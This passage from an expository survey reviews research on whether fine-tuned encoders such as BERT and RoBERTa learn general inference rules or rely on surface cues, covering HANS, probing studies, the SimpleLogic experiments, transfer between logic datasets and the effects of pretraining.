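The evidence for cues in the hypothesis is much stronger. In 33.1% of all test pairs, the hypothesis-only model had labelled the hypothesis correctly and the full model was right about the original table but wrong about the altered one. In another 6.5%, the hypothesis-only model had also been correct, but the full model was right only about the altered table. The difference between these two figures accounts for nearly all of the drop in accuracy from 72% to 44%.

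Training on altered tables helped less than HANS-like training had helped BERT. Further fine-tuning on 300 of them raised accuracy on altered tables with reversed labels from 44% to 52%, but lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set from 75% to 67%. The training method may partly explain the weaker result, since McCoy and colleagues mixed their new examples into the full training data, while Gupta and colleagues continued training on the altered examples alone.

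### Knowledge a model holds and knowledge it uses

A model that fails HANS isn't applying the right rule to those sentences, but it may still have the information the rule requires, as McCoy and colleagues pointed out in 2019. Pretrained BERT is good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects, yet after fine-tuning it misjudged every example that swapped subject and object.

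Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, turned this into two predictions. If BERT already represents grammar but hasn't learned that grammar matters for NLI, a few examples of one construction should improve its performance on others. If it doesn't represent grammar, it should need many examples of every construction.

They took sentences from MultiNLI and swapped subject and object. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and the pair was labelled to show that the second doesn't follow from the first. They added 1,215 such pairs to the training data, an increase of about 0.4%. Average accuracy on the lexical overlap items where the heuristic fails rose from 28% to 73%. It also rose for constructions that the new examples did not contain, from 41%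 to 89% for phrases like "behind the manager" and from 33% to 83% for relative clauses such as "who the tourists saw". On passives it rose only from 1% to 13%.

These results are averages over 15 runs with the new examples and 100 without, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the difference. BERT seems to have had usable information about several constructions but not to have learned to apply it from training on MultiNLI. For passives, BERT may have lacked the information or needed more examples to use it.

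Delbari and Pilehvar (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Generalization in NLI Models*, looked for such information inside the models. They fine-tuned encoders on MultiNLI and then froze their weights. They trained a new linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the correct label for a HANS pair from the vector that the output layer normally uses to choose a label. They then tested the probe on other HANS pairs.

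BERT's own output layer correctly classified 32% of the items where word overlap points to the wrong answer, and about 65% of HANS as a whole. The new classifier, using the same encoder, got 95.6% of HANS right, but only 56% with randomly shuffled labels. The gap was larger on a test of numerical reasoning, where BERT scored 43% and the new classifier 97%. Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that the encoder often holds the relevant knowledge but the output layer draws its boundaries in the wrong place.

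They also attribute most of the variation between runs to the output layer. One of their BERT models scored 68% on HANS and another 53%, but with new classifiers, both encoders scored about 95%.

A score of 95.6% is weaker evidence than it looks, because every HANS template has a single correct label. The new classifier could score well by recognising the templates and learning the label for each, even if the encoder doesn't represent entailment. Shuffling the labels of individual pairs doesn't rule this out, because it also breaks the link between template and label. A better control would train the classifier on some templates and test it on others, as McCoy and colleagues did with whole models.

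Delbari and Pilehvar have evidence that the result isn't automatic. They fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases and tested it on PAWS, where many sentence pairs share most of their words but differ in meaning. A new classifier trained on that encoder scored 61%, against 57% with shuffled labels. For NLI, the new classifier's accuracy on HANS rose as the encoder trained on more of MultiNLI, which suggests that fine-tuning itself contributed useful information.

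Ordinary training data may not be enough to teach a model to use whatever information its vectors contain. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only the output layer on MultiNLI examples selected so that the suspected cues no longer predicted the label, and HANS accuracy did not improve. Delbari and Pilehvar fine-tuned the whole model on a version of MultiNLI in which each level of word overlap had equal numbers of the three labels. BERT's accuracy rose from 32% to 49% on pairs where overlap suggests the wrong label and fell from 98% to 79% on pairs where it suggests the right one. The model predicted entailment less often but was no better at distinguishing entailment from non-entailment.

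Applying the correct rule and following the word-overlap cue may not be separate processes. *The Heuristic Core* (2024) examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that control which tokens draw on which others. It found that some heads that seem to compute word overlap in BERT are also necessary for its correct answers on HANS. Removing one of them lowered accuracy on subject-object swaps by more than 40%. In models that get these items right, other heads seem to build on the overlap computation instead of replacing it.

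Ray Choudhury and colleagues' criterion requires a model to rely on the relevant information, so information that never affects its answers doesn't count. BERT's failure on HANS therefore still counts as a failure despite the 2025 results. Those results do suggest another explanation for failures on unseen comparison words. An encoder might represent "more junior" correctly but have an output layer that never learned to use that representation. Researchers could test this by training a probe on some of the new phrases and testing it on the rest.

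## Changing how logic problems are sampled while the rules stay the same

HANS and the comparison questions use ordinary English, so a model can fail them because it misreads a word or a construction. Artificial logic problems remove most of that difficulty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT-base on such problems, then tested it on problems generated by a different method but with the same vocabulary, sentence patterns and rules of logic. On the hardest problems, BERT's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 57.3%.

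### Facts, rules and a query

Zhang and colleagues call their class of problems SimpleLogic. Each problem gives some facts about a person named Alice and some if-then rules, and asks whether a further statement about Alice follows. Here is a cut-down version of one of them:

- Facts: Alice is lonely. Alice is tender.
- Rules: If lonely, then tame. If tender, then hypocritical. If lonely and hypocritical, then perfect. If tame, then friendly. If friendly, then dull. If glamorous, then careless.
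- Query: Is Alice dull?

A standard procedure called forward chaining solves these logic problems. It applies every rule whose conditions are all known to hold, adds the conclusions to the list of known statements, and repeats until it reaches the query or finds nothing new.

| Round | Newly proved |
|---|---|
| 1 | tame, hypocritical |
| 2 | perfect, friendly |
| 3 | dull |

The answer is true, and the problem has a depth of 3 because the proof takes three rounds. If the query were "careless", the answer would be false, because nothing in the problem makes Alice glamorous and anything the rules can't prove counts as false.

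The full version of this problem has more than 60 rules. A SimpleLogic problem uses between 5 and 30 adjectives from a list of 150, and up to four times as many rules as adjectives. Each rule has one to three conditions. Depth ranges from 0 to 6, and at depth 0 the query may be one of the facts. The rules link the adjectives arbitrarily, so their ordinary meanings don't help.

### Hand-set weights that solve every problem

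Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT with n layers can solve any SimpleLogic problem that takes at most n − 2 rounds of forward chaining, so BERT doesn't fail on such problems because it is too small. For the proof, they chose weights that make the network carry out forward chaining. The first layer converts the text into a list of rules, each middle layer performs one round, and the last layer gives the answer.

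In the converted list, each rule has its own vector, with room for three conditions and a conclusion. Every condition or conclusion consists of a code for an adjective and a truth value. Rules with fewer than three conditions get dummy conditions that are always true. A round then has two steps:

- Each condition looks for conclusions with the same code, using the layer's attention heads. It takes on a value between 0.8 and 1 if one of those conclusions is already true, and between 0 and 0.2 if none is.
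- The layer adds up the values of the rule's three conditions. If the sum is s, the conclusion's new value is 10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)].

If all three conditions are true, s is at least 2.4 and the conclusion gets the value 1. If any is false, s is at most 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2 and the conclusion gets 0. In the example, "perfect" stays at 0 in the first round because "hypocritical" isn't true yet, then changes to 1 in the second.

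Zhang and colleagues built this network with 12 layers, the same number as BERT-base, and it solved every problem up to depth 10. SimpleLogic problems only go up to depth 6, so when a trained BERT fails on them, the cause isn't a lack of capacity.

The proof doesn't show that training can find such weights, or even keep them. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 demonstration by Van den Broeck, who co-wrote the SimpleLogic study, that when a transformer's weights already solve a logic problem exactly, further training on examples of the same problem can destroy the exact solution.

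### Two ways to generate problems

Zhang and colleagues generated test problems in two ways, neither of which gave every possible problem the same chance of being chosen. Large problems vastly outnumber small ones, so with equal chances, more than 99.99% of the sample would have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules.

Rule-priority sampling first picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, so that small and large problems both occur often. It then fills in the facts, rules and query at random and finds the label by forward chaining.

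Label-priority sampling starts from the answers by deciding at random which adjectives are true of Alice. It then arranges all the adjectives, true and false, in levels. Each adjective above the lowest level gets a rule whose conditions come from the level below and have the same truth value as the adjective. Finally, it adds random rules that don't contradict the chosen answers.

Zhang and colleagues generated the same number of problems at each depth. The 2022 preprint gives this number as 80,000 and the version published in 2023 gives it as 40,000, though both report identical scores. They trained one BERT-base on each kind of data. The table shows the models' accuracy in per cent.

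| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

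Forward chaining gives the right answer no matter how a problem was sampled, so a model that had learned it would do equally well in all four rows.

Each kind of data may lack something the other supplies, so Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on a mixture of the two. They tested it on new problems from the mixture and on a modified label-priority set, in which a true statement tends to have more alternative proofs.

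| Tested on | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same mixture | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Modified label-priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

Training on the mixture didn't prepare BERT for even this small change. Zhang and colleagues say they found no evidence that adding more kinds of data would eventually produce a model that reasons, though they report results for only this one mixture.

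### Why the number of rules predicts the label

If BERT didn't learn forward chaining, something else must explain its accuracy of 95% or more on problems sampled the same way as its training data. Zhang and colleagues propose that it uses statistical features, which are countable properties of a problem that correlate with its label, such as the number of rules.

A small example shows why the number of rules correlates with whether the query can be proved. Suppose there are three adjectives, A, B and C, where A is a fact, B is the query, and each rule has one condition. Six rules are possible: A→B, A→C, B→A, B→C, C→A and C→B. If a problem has one rule, picked at random, B follows only if that rule is A→B, a chance of 1 in 6. If it has two different rules, there are 15 possible pairs. Five of them contain A→B, and one more, A→C with C→B, proves B indirectly, so the chance rises to 6 in 15.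 The chances for larger sets of rules can be counted the same way.

| Number of rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that B follows | 17% | 40% | 65% | 87% | 100% |

An extra rule may create a new proof but can't undo an old one, so adding rules can only raise the chance that a problem's label is "true". In the rule-priority data, 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules have the label "true", compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. A model could therefore guess many labels from the length of the input.

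Other properties work the same way. More facts make a query more likely to follow, while more conditions per rule make it less likely, because each added condition makes a rule harder to satisfy. Zhang and colleagues measure conditions per rule with a "branching factor", the average number of adjectives per rule, counting each fact as a rule with one adjective.

Zhang and colleagues argue that statistical features, such as a query being more likely to follow when there are more rules, are inherent in logic and will appear in any dataset not designed to prevent them. The argument assumes that the extra rules don't depend on the answer. Label-priority sampling breaks this assumption by choosing the answers first. Zhang and colleagues still found the upward trend under label-priority and uniform sampling, but its shape differed with each sampling method. A model that had learned the trend from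 one kind of data would therefore misjudge the others.

These features are not lexical patterns. The same 150 adjectives occur in training and testing, and no adjective indicates "true" or "false". BERT's failure on SimpleLogic therefore can't come from an unknown word, which was the main doubt about the test with "more junior" and "less old". The failure also can't show that BERT ties answers to particular words, but it supports the broader claim that a model can score highly after fine-tuning without learning the general operation.

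New words can cause a separate failure in logic problems. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained small decoder-only models on generated problems much like the rule-priority ones, with the models writing out each step. The vectors of symbols that never occur in training become so similar that the model can barely distinguish them. The models solved problems with new symbols reliably only after a combination of changes, including a mechanism for copying symbols from the input and measures to keep the vectors distinct.

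### Removing one feature from the data

Zhang and colleagues made a balanced version of the rule-priority data to test whether BERT uses the number of rules to predict the answer. For each number of rules up to 80, half of the problems are true and half are false. The dataset's size and its mix of small and large problems are unchanged. The table gives accuracy at depth 6.

| Trained on | Rule-priority test | Balanced test | Label-priority test |
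|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Balanced rule-priority | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

The model trained on ordinary rule-priority data lost 7.2 points on the balanced test. Zhang and colleagues say that only its use of the number of rules can explain this. But the model trained on balanced data also lost 2.6 points, so the balanced problems seem to be slightly harder. That leaves 4.6 points to be explained by the first model's use of the number of rules and anything that varies with it, such as the number of facts.

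On label-priority problems, balancing raised accuracy by 10.8 points, closing a little over a quarter of the original 38-point gap. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest to features they didn't remove, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it. They also don't report how much accuracy varied between training runs. Scores on HANS varied by tens of points between runs of the same model, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

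Balancing is costly because it means throwing problems away. Suppose a share p of the problems with a given feature value have the commoner label. To keep N such problems with equal labels, N/2 must have the rarer one. Each batch of N supplies only (1 − p)N of those, so the number of batches k must satisfy

k(1 − p)N ≥ N/2, or k ≥ 1 / (2(1 − p)).

The next table applies this to one combination of features in the rule-priority data.

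| Features held fixed | Share labelled "true" | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts, branching factor of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 times |
| 15 facts, the same branching factor, 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

These are minimums, because other combinations may be even more lopsided. To balance the number of rules alone, Zhang and colleagues generated ten times the data, which took 20 hours on a 40-core processor. Balancing up to 110 rules instead of 80 would have taken more than 100 times the data. They conclude that removing many features at once is computationally infeasible.

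That conclusion holds for their method, which generates problems first and discards the surplus. It takes less computation to choose, for each set of facts and rules, a provable query half of the time and an unprovable one the other half. The three features in the table (the number of facts, the number of rules and the branching factor) then no longer predict the label, provided that every set offers both kinds of query. György and colleagues and Lazić and colleagues both choose a provable query with probability one half in their later versions of these problems. *RobustLR* (2022) describes another deduction dataset, which includes negation partly to control exactly the balance of true and false statements in each set of rules. Features that involve the query, such as how many rules have it as their conclusion, can still predict the label after such changes.

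### How much the training data covers

Zhang and colleagues find the failure more surprising than an ordinary out-of-distribution failure because every SimpleLogic problem has a positive probability of appearing in the training data, but that probability can be extremely small. With 30 adjectives, there are 122,670 possible rules of one to three conditions, and more than 10⁴⁰⁰ ways to choose 120 of them. A training set of half a million problems contains almost none of these combinations, and may contain few problems that resemble the label-priority ones.

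György and colleagues show that a positive probability guarantees little. Their example, which is close to the comparison of dates, uses pairs of random whole numbers between 0 and 1,048,575. One rule tests whether the left number is larger than the right, and another tests whether it is at least as large. The rules give different answers only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in a million pairs. György and colleagues prove that any learning method needs at least 1/(2q) random examples to tell two rules apart reliably, where q is the chance that the rules give different answers. In this case, that is about 524,000 examples. With fewer, any method has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify one of the two rules.

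This can't be the whole explanation for BERT, which got 43% of the label-priority problems wrong at depth 6, not just rare exceptions. BERT did not learn forward chaining, since forward chaining works on rare problems too, but whether it could learn it from better-chosen data remains open. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) gives some reason for optimism by proving that, in a simplified setting, a transformer trained by reinforcement to follow a chain of links learns to step forward correctly if simple examples are common enough in the training data.

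As Zhang and colleagues print it, label-priority sampling cannot generate every problem. Suppose the only fact is "lonely" and the only rules are "if lonely, then tame" and "if lonely and tame, then friendly". True adjectives on the lowest level always become facts, so "lonely" is on that level and "tame" is above it. The procedure requires a rule for "friendly" whose conditions all come from a single level, but the only rule for "friendly" uses conditions from two. The rule-priority test may therefore have included kinds of problem that the model trained on label-priority data could not have seen in training. This makes its low scores weaker evidence than those of the model trained on rule-priority data.

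### Success on shallow problems

The model trained on rule-priority data scored 99.8% on shallow label-priority problems at depth 1 and 96.0% at depth 3. A model couldn't reach these scores just by counting rules. Zhang and colleagues reply that BERT never reaches 100%, even on data sampled the same way as its training data, and that this is expected if it relies on correlations. But a model that chained rules with occasional errors would also fall short of 100%.

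BERT may have learned to chain for a few rounds and to rely on statistical features when a proof is longer. In the balancing experiment, removing the number of rules as a clue made almost no difference to label-priority scores up to depth 2, but raised them by 1.6 points at depth 3, 2.7 at depth 4, 6.3 at depth 5 and 10.8 at depth 6. This fits the account, since the clue mattered most where chaining would be hardest. BERT dropped to chance level only on the deepest problems, although György and colleagues summarise the SimpleLogic results as a drop to chance level.

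By contrast, the model trained on label-priority data scored only 66.9% at depth 1 on rule-priority problems, and its accuracy rose from 53.0% at depth 2 to 69.2% at depth 6. If it were chaining rules with occasional errors, its accuracy should have fallen as proofs got longer. Relying on surface patterns could produce the rise if the labels become more unbalanced at greater depths. Zhang and colleagues don't report the share of true labels at each depth, so the exact score that guessing would produce is unknown.

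Training might produce such habits because it favours simple functions. In *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) studied networks that learn logical functions while one input feature stays fixed during training. They suggest that gradient descent, the usual training method, favours functions that combine only a few inputs at a time. A count of rules adds up many small clues almost independently, whereas a six-step proof depends on many inputs jointly. Abbe and colleagues didn't test SimpleLogic, so their hypothesis may not apply to it.

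The failure also occurs in T5, a transformer that reads its input with an encoder and writes its answer with a decoder. The published version of *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) added experiments in which T5, like BERT, was nearly perfect on its training distribution, failed badly on others and generalised better after balancing. The main text describes these results only in words and leaves the details to an appendix. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) later used SimpleLogic to compare encoders with decoder-only models.

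Zhang and colleagues report no human scores. People would probably make mistakes on a six-step proof hidden among 100 rules, especially without pencil and paper. But a person who knew the procedure would have no reason to do far better on one kind of sample than on another of the same depth.

### Transfer between logic datasets

If fine-tuning on one set of logic problems teaches a model some general logic, the model should have a head start on another set. Pirozelli, José and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models*, tested this with RoBERTa-large and four datasets:

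- FOLIO, a small collection of arguments that people wrote;
- LogicNLI, which fills logical templates with words and has four labels;
- RuleTaker, whose if-then rules resemble those of SimpleLogic but include negation and more varied English;
- SimpleLogic, in the balanced rule-priority version.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on each dataset, froze its weights and replaced its output layer with a probe. They then trained the probe on one of the datasets and measured its accuracy on that dataset. The table shows the results for three of the fine-tuned models and for RoBERTa-large before fine-tuning.

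| Model under the probe | FOLIO | LogicNLI | RuleTaker | SimpleLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 32.9% | 25.5% | 50.0% | 61.2% |
| Fine-tuned on LogicNLI | 36.6% | 68.0% | 69.4% | 62.1% |
| Fine-tuned on RuleTaker | 40.3% | 36.0% | 99.4% | 62.9% |
| Fine-tuned on SimpleLogic | 32.9% | 25.4% | 51.0% | 92.4% |
| Always choosing the commonest label | 35.3% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on SimpleLogic did not help it on RuleTaker, even though both datasets require chaining if-then rules. Pirozelli and colleagues conclude that the models acquired little or no general logical ability and mostly learned features of each dataset. However, they also report that fine-tuning on LogicNLI raised accuracy on RuleTaker from 50.0% to 69.4%, and fine-tuning on RuleTaker raised accuracy on LogicNLI from 25.5% to 36.0%. These gains may come from learning part of the logic,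 such as how to handle negation, or only from familiarity with similar sentences.

A low probe score doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant information, because the probe reads only the vector for the special token at the start of the input. The model might compute parts of a RuleTaker proof in the vectors of other tokens without passing the result to that one. A fairer test of whether SimpleLogic training gives a head start would be to train the whole model briefly on RuleTaker and compare its progress with that of a model that had never seen SimpleLogic.

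The SimpleLogic model's training was also poorly suited to learning logic. Pirozelli and colleagues trained it on 11,341 problems, a small fraction of the number Zhang and colleagues used. The problems averaged 467 words, and RoBERTa reads at most 512 tokens, so many of them must have been truncated. The labels then did not always follow from the remaining text, which would favour learning statistical features.

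High probe scores also need careful interpretation. The pretrained model reached 61.2% on SimpleLogic without any fine-tuning on logic, and the number of rules may again explain this. In the balanced data, true and false labels are equally common among problems with up to 80 rules, but most problems with more than 80 rules are still true. Pirozelli and colleagues then removed true problems until there were as many true problems as false ones overall. If they removed them at random, most of the remaining problems with up to 80 rules were false, and the number of rules predicted the label once more. If a tenth of the problems had more than 80 rules and 95% of those were true, answering "true" for those problems and "false" for the rest would be right about 58% of the time.

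Pirozelli and colleagues also attached probes to each layer of the fine-tuned models. Probe accuracy rose mainly in the last few layers, but on SimpleLogic it also rose in the first few. They take the early rise as a possible sign of superficial features such as the number of premises. The hand-built BERT would also show an early rise, because it solves shallow problems in its lower layers and deeper ones in its higher layers. Splitting probe accuracy by problem depth would help distinguish the two explanations, since a model that chains rules should solve shallow problems in earlier layers than deep ones.

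### Contradictions in fragments of English

Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022), in *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, asked a different question, whether a set of sentences can all be true together. In one example, every artist is a beekeeper, every beekeeper is a carpenter, no carpenter is a dentist, and some artist is a dentist. These sentences cannot all be true, because the artist in the last one would have to be a carpenter and so could not be a dentist.

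Schlegel and colleagues defined five fragments of English, each with a fixed list of sentence patterns. The simplest has sentences like those above, plus nouns such as "non-artist". Others add verbs ("every artist chases some beekeeper") or relative clauses ("every artist who is a dentist is a carpenter"). A program randomly generated sets of 15 to 30 sentences, and an automated theorem prover supplied the labels. The test used different nouns and verbs from training. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, XLNet and ELECTRA, another pretrained encoder, and averaged their scores. Accuracy on random sets ranged from 74% to 94%, depending on the fragment, so the models did well despite the unfamiliar nouns and verbs.

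Most contradictions in random sets have short proofs. Schlegel and colleagues therefore trained one group of models on ordinary contradictions and another only on contradictions with proofs of at least 22 lines. Both groups also trained on consistent sets. The table shows how often each group recognised contradictions in three of the fragments.

| Fragment | Ordinary training, short proofs | Ordinary training, long proofs | Long-proof training, short proofs | Long-proof training, long proofs |
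|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 98% | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| With verbs | 99% | 74% | 61% | 94% |
| With relative clauses | 99% | 70% | 33% | 99% |

Here "short" proofs have at most 12 lines and "long" ones at least 42. Difficulty alone could explain the drop on long proofs after ordinary training, but not the drop on short proofs after training on long ones. A model that can detect contradictions with long proofs should also detect those with short proofs, yet the models missed two thirds of the latter in the fragment with relative clauses. They seem to have learned what contradictory sets in their training data usually look like. However, the theorem prover doesn't always find the shortest proof, so some of the "long" problems may be easier than they appear.

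Schlegel and colleagues also built contradictions deliberately, by planting a chain of sentences that leads to a contradiction and then adding random sentences that don't create a shorter one. To make the consistent counterpart, they reversed one link in the chain, for example by changing "every artist is a beekeeper" to "every beekeeper is an artist". The two kinds of problem then have much the same surface features, without discarding as much data as Zhang and colleagues had to.

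In the simplest fragment, models trained on random sets scored 65% on these constructed problems. RoBERTa trained on constructed problems with chains of two to six links scored 96% on a test with chains of up to ten. This is better evidence of a general procedure than any SimpleLogic result, because the test included chains longer than any in training. But the same model scored only 54% on random sets from that fragment, although its training had covered every form a contradiction can take there.

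More varied training helped in the fragment with verbs. Models trained on a single type of constructed contradiction scored 48% on random sets. RoBERTa scored 88% when it was trained on these problems together with the constructed ones from the simplest fragment, compared with 93% for models trained on random sets. Training on two narrow kinds of data therefore generalised to a third kind, which did not happen in the experiment with mixed SimpleLogic data.

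## Tracing the failure to pretraining, fine-tuning data or model size

In the experiments on contradictions, training on two narrow kinds of problem prepared RoBERTa for a third, so fine-tuning data can change what an encoder learns. Pretraining and model size may also matter. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one and keep the others as constant as possible.

### Rules learned from invented facts

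Any fact used in a test may already have appeared in a model's pretraining data if that data included Wikipedia, so it is hard to tell inference from recall. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, avoided this problem by pretraining BERT from scratch on invented facts. Each fact links two things through a relation, as in "leopards are faster than sheep", but with artificial strings instead of words.

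They made a separate collection of facts for each of six rules and withheld 10% of the facts that follow from others. BERT then had to fill in the last word of each withheld fact. The input didn't include the premise, so BERT had to use what it had stored in its weights. The table gives the 2020 results, with ordinary words in place of the artificial ones.

| Rule | Example | Precision on withheld facts |
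|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Barack married Michelle, so Michelle married Barack | 98.4% |
| Equivalence | A bird can fly, so a bird is able to fly | 98.3% |
| Inversion | John loves soccer, so soccer thrills John | 87.2% |
| Implication | A dog is a mammal, so a dog has hair | 80.5% |
| Negation | Jupiter is big, so Jupiter is not small | 20.5% |
| Composition | Leopards are faster than sheep and sheep are faster than snails, so leopards are faster than snails | 0.01% |

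BERT had stored the premises, since it completed more than 99.9% of the training facts correctly in every collection, but it failed on negation and composition.

To handle negation, BERT has to learn which attributes are opposites, such as "big" and "small". Precision rose to 91% when Kassner and colleagues cut the number of attributes from 1,000 to 125. If the number of facts stayed the same, each pair of opposites appeared eight times as often. BERT still hadn't learned what "not" means in general. When the researchers added attributes that have no opposite, BERT predicted the same attribute with and without "not" in 38% of cases.

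For composition, they sorted the entities into groups of ten whose members all behave alike, so that if one plane is faster than one car, every plane is faster than every car. They also added facts stating which entities belong together. Precision then peaked at 76%, but BERT may not have been combining two facts. Ten planes and ten bikes give 100 facts of the form "this plane is faster than that bike", and about 90 of them were in the training data. BERT could predict the rest from the pattern that each plane is faster than most of the bikes, without using the facts about cars.

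The high score for symmetry is also misleading. Half of the relations in that collection appeared only in random facts, yet BERT reversed nearly all of those facts too. Kassner and colleagues point out that its training data contained no evidence against doing so. They therefore added relations in which the same entity often appears on both sides but no fact appears in reverse. BERT treated only 14.9% of the withheld facts of this kind as non-symmetric. This error matters for comparison because "older than" can't be reversed.

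The same study tested the released BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on real comparisons, by checking which of "larger" and "smaller" better fits the blank in sentences like "Jupiter is ___ than Mercury". Even the more consistent of the two contradicted itself on 36 of 45 pairs of planets. The models also often gave the same completion for "is the opposite of" and "is the same as", as in "high is the same as low". They had apparently learned that words like "high" and "low" belong together but not how their meanings differ. An encoder with this weakness could confuse "more junior" with "more senior".

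### Abilities that develop during pretraining

The invented collections were far smaller than ordinary pretraining data and taught one rule each. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) instead followed RoBERTa-base through pretraining on 205 gigabytes of ordinary text, testing about 62 copies of the model saved along the way. On one set of grammar probes, 97% of the total improvement came in the first fifth of training. On most tests of factual knowledge and common sense, the model needed more than half of the training to reach the same share of its total improvement.

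The reasoning tests from *oLMpics* followed no common pattern.

| Test | Example | RoBERTa-base during pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a shared category | A ferry and a floatplane are both a type of ___ | Clearest improvement |
| Finding the oldest of three people | Of people aged 23, 38 and 31, the ___ is oldest | Slight improvement |
| Choosing "not" or "really" | It was ___ hot, it was really cold | Rose quickly, fell, then rose again |
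| Comparing the usual sizes of objects | An airplane is usually much ___ than another object | Stayed near guessing |
| Judging how often something is true | A chicken ___ has horns | Best before training, then mostly declined |

An untrained network knows nothing about chickens, so its best score on the last test was luck, and the decline doesn't mean that it lost a skill. The failure to compare sizes is more informative, but it doesn't apply to every encoder or every comparison. Talmor and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large compares ages almost perfectly without fine-tuning.

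Liu and colleagues also varied the pretraining text. Increasing the amount of Wikipedia text from 4 to 12 gigabytes changed little, whereas a 36-gigabyte mixture of Wikipedia, news and stories improved the results for every type of knowledge. They suggest that variety may matter more than quantity. A 12-gigabyte mixture would have been a better test, because the one they used was also three times as large as the larger Wikipedia set.

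### Knowing a feature and preferring it

An encoder may represent a grammatical feature but base its answers on something simpler. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured how much pretraining RoBERTa needs before it prefers the grammatical feature. They fine-tuned models on sentences whose labels fit two rules equally well. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences labelled 0 had neither. Each test sentence had only one of the two properties, so the model's answers showed which rule it had adopted.

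Warstadt and colleagues used 20 such tasks, each pairing one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. They pretrained 12 models on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the released RoBERTa-base, whose pretraining text they estimate at 30 billion words. They also replaced up to 1% of the fine-tuning examples with counterexamples that fit the grammatical rule but contradict the surface one.

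| Pretraining text | Counterexamples needed before the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | The change was incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | The change was already under way with none |

When only one feature fit the labels, most models learned it, often after little pretraining, but models pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four grammatical features. Much of the later pretraining therefore changed which features the models preferred. Even RoBERTa-base adopted the surface rule much of the time.

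The effect of the last increase, from 1 billion to 30 billion words, is hard to isolate because RoBERTa-base was also trained on news and web text that the other models were not, and Warstadt and colleagues had only one model at that scale. They also considered smaller networks for the smaller amounts of text, so model size may account for some of the differences.

In a footnote, they report trying to train the models to recognise sentences containing antonyms, such as "The little girl likes the big dog". Only RoBERTa-base succeeded. Antonyms seem to take much more pretraining to learn than most of the grammatical features, which would help explain why an encoder can handle sentence structure and still fail on comparisons such as "less old" or "more junior".

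### Pretraining on shuffled words

"The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" differ only in word order. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested how much pretraining on normal word order contributes to an encoder's scores. They pretrained RoBERTa-base on sentences with shuffled words, then fine-tuned it on normal sentences. The table gives accuracy in per cent. PAWS asks whether two sentences with many words in common mean the same thing. The agreement test checks whether the model, without fine-tuning, prefers the correct verb form, and guessing would score 50%.

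| Pretraining | MultiNLI | PAWS | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sentences | 86.1 | 94.5 | 91.2 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 82.6 | 89.7 | 59.0 |
| Words drawn at random according to frequency | 71.9 | 58.6 | 65.4 |
| None | 65.7 | 56.6 | not reported |

Shuffling the words in each sentence during pretraining lowered MultiNLI accuracy by only 3.5 points, although it severely damaged the model's handling of verb agreement. Sinha and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps mainly by teaching a model which words occur together. Some models scored above 80% on MultiNLI after fine-tuning on shuffled sentences. If a model can do a task this well without learning word order in fine-tuning, the task does little to train it to use order, which fits BERT's failures on HANS.

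The study also gives a reason to be cautious about probes. A probe trained to recover sentence structure scored 80.4% on the normal model and 74.2% on the one pretrained on random words. The second model had no sentences to learn structure from, so the probe must have learned much of the task itself.

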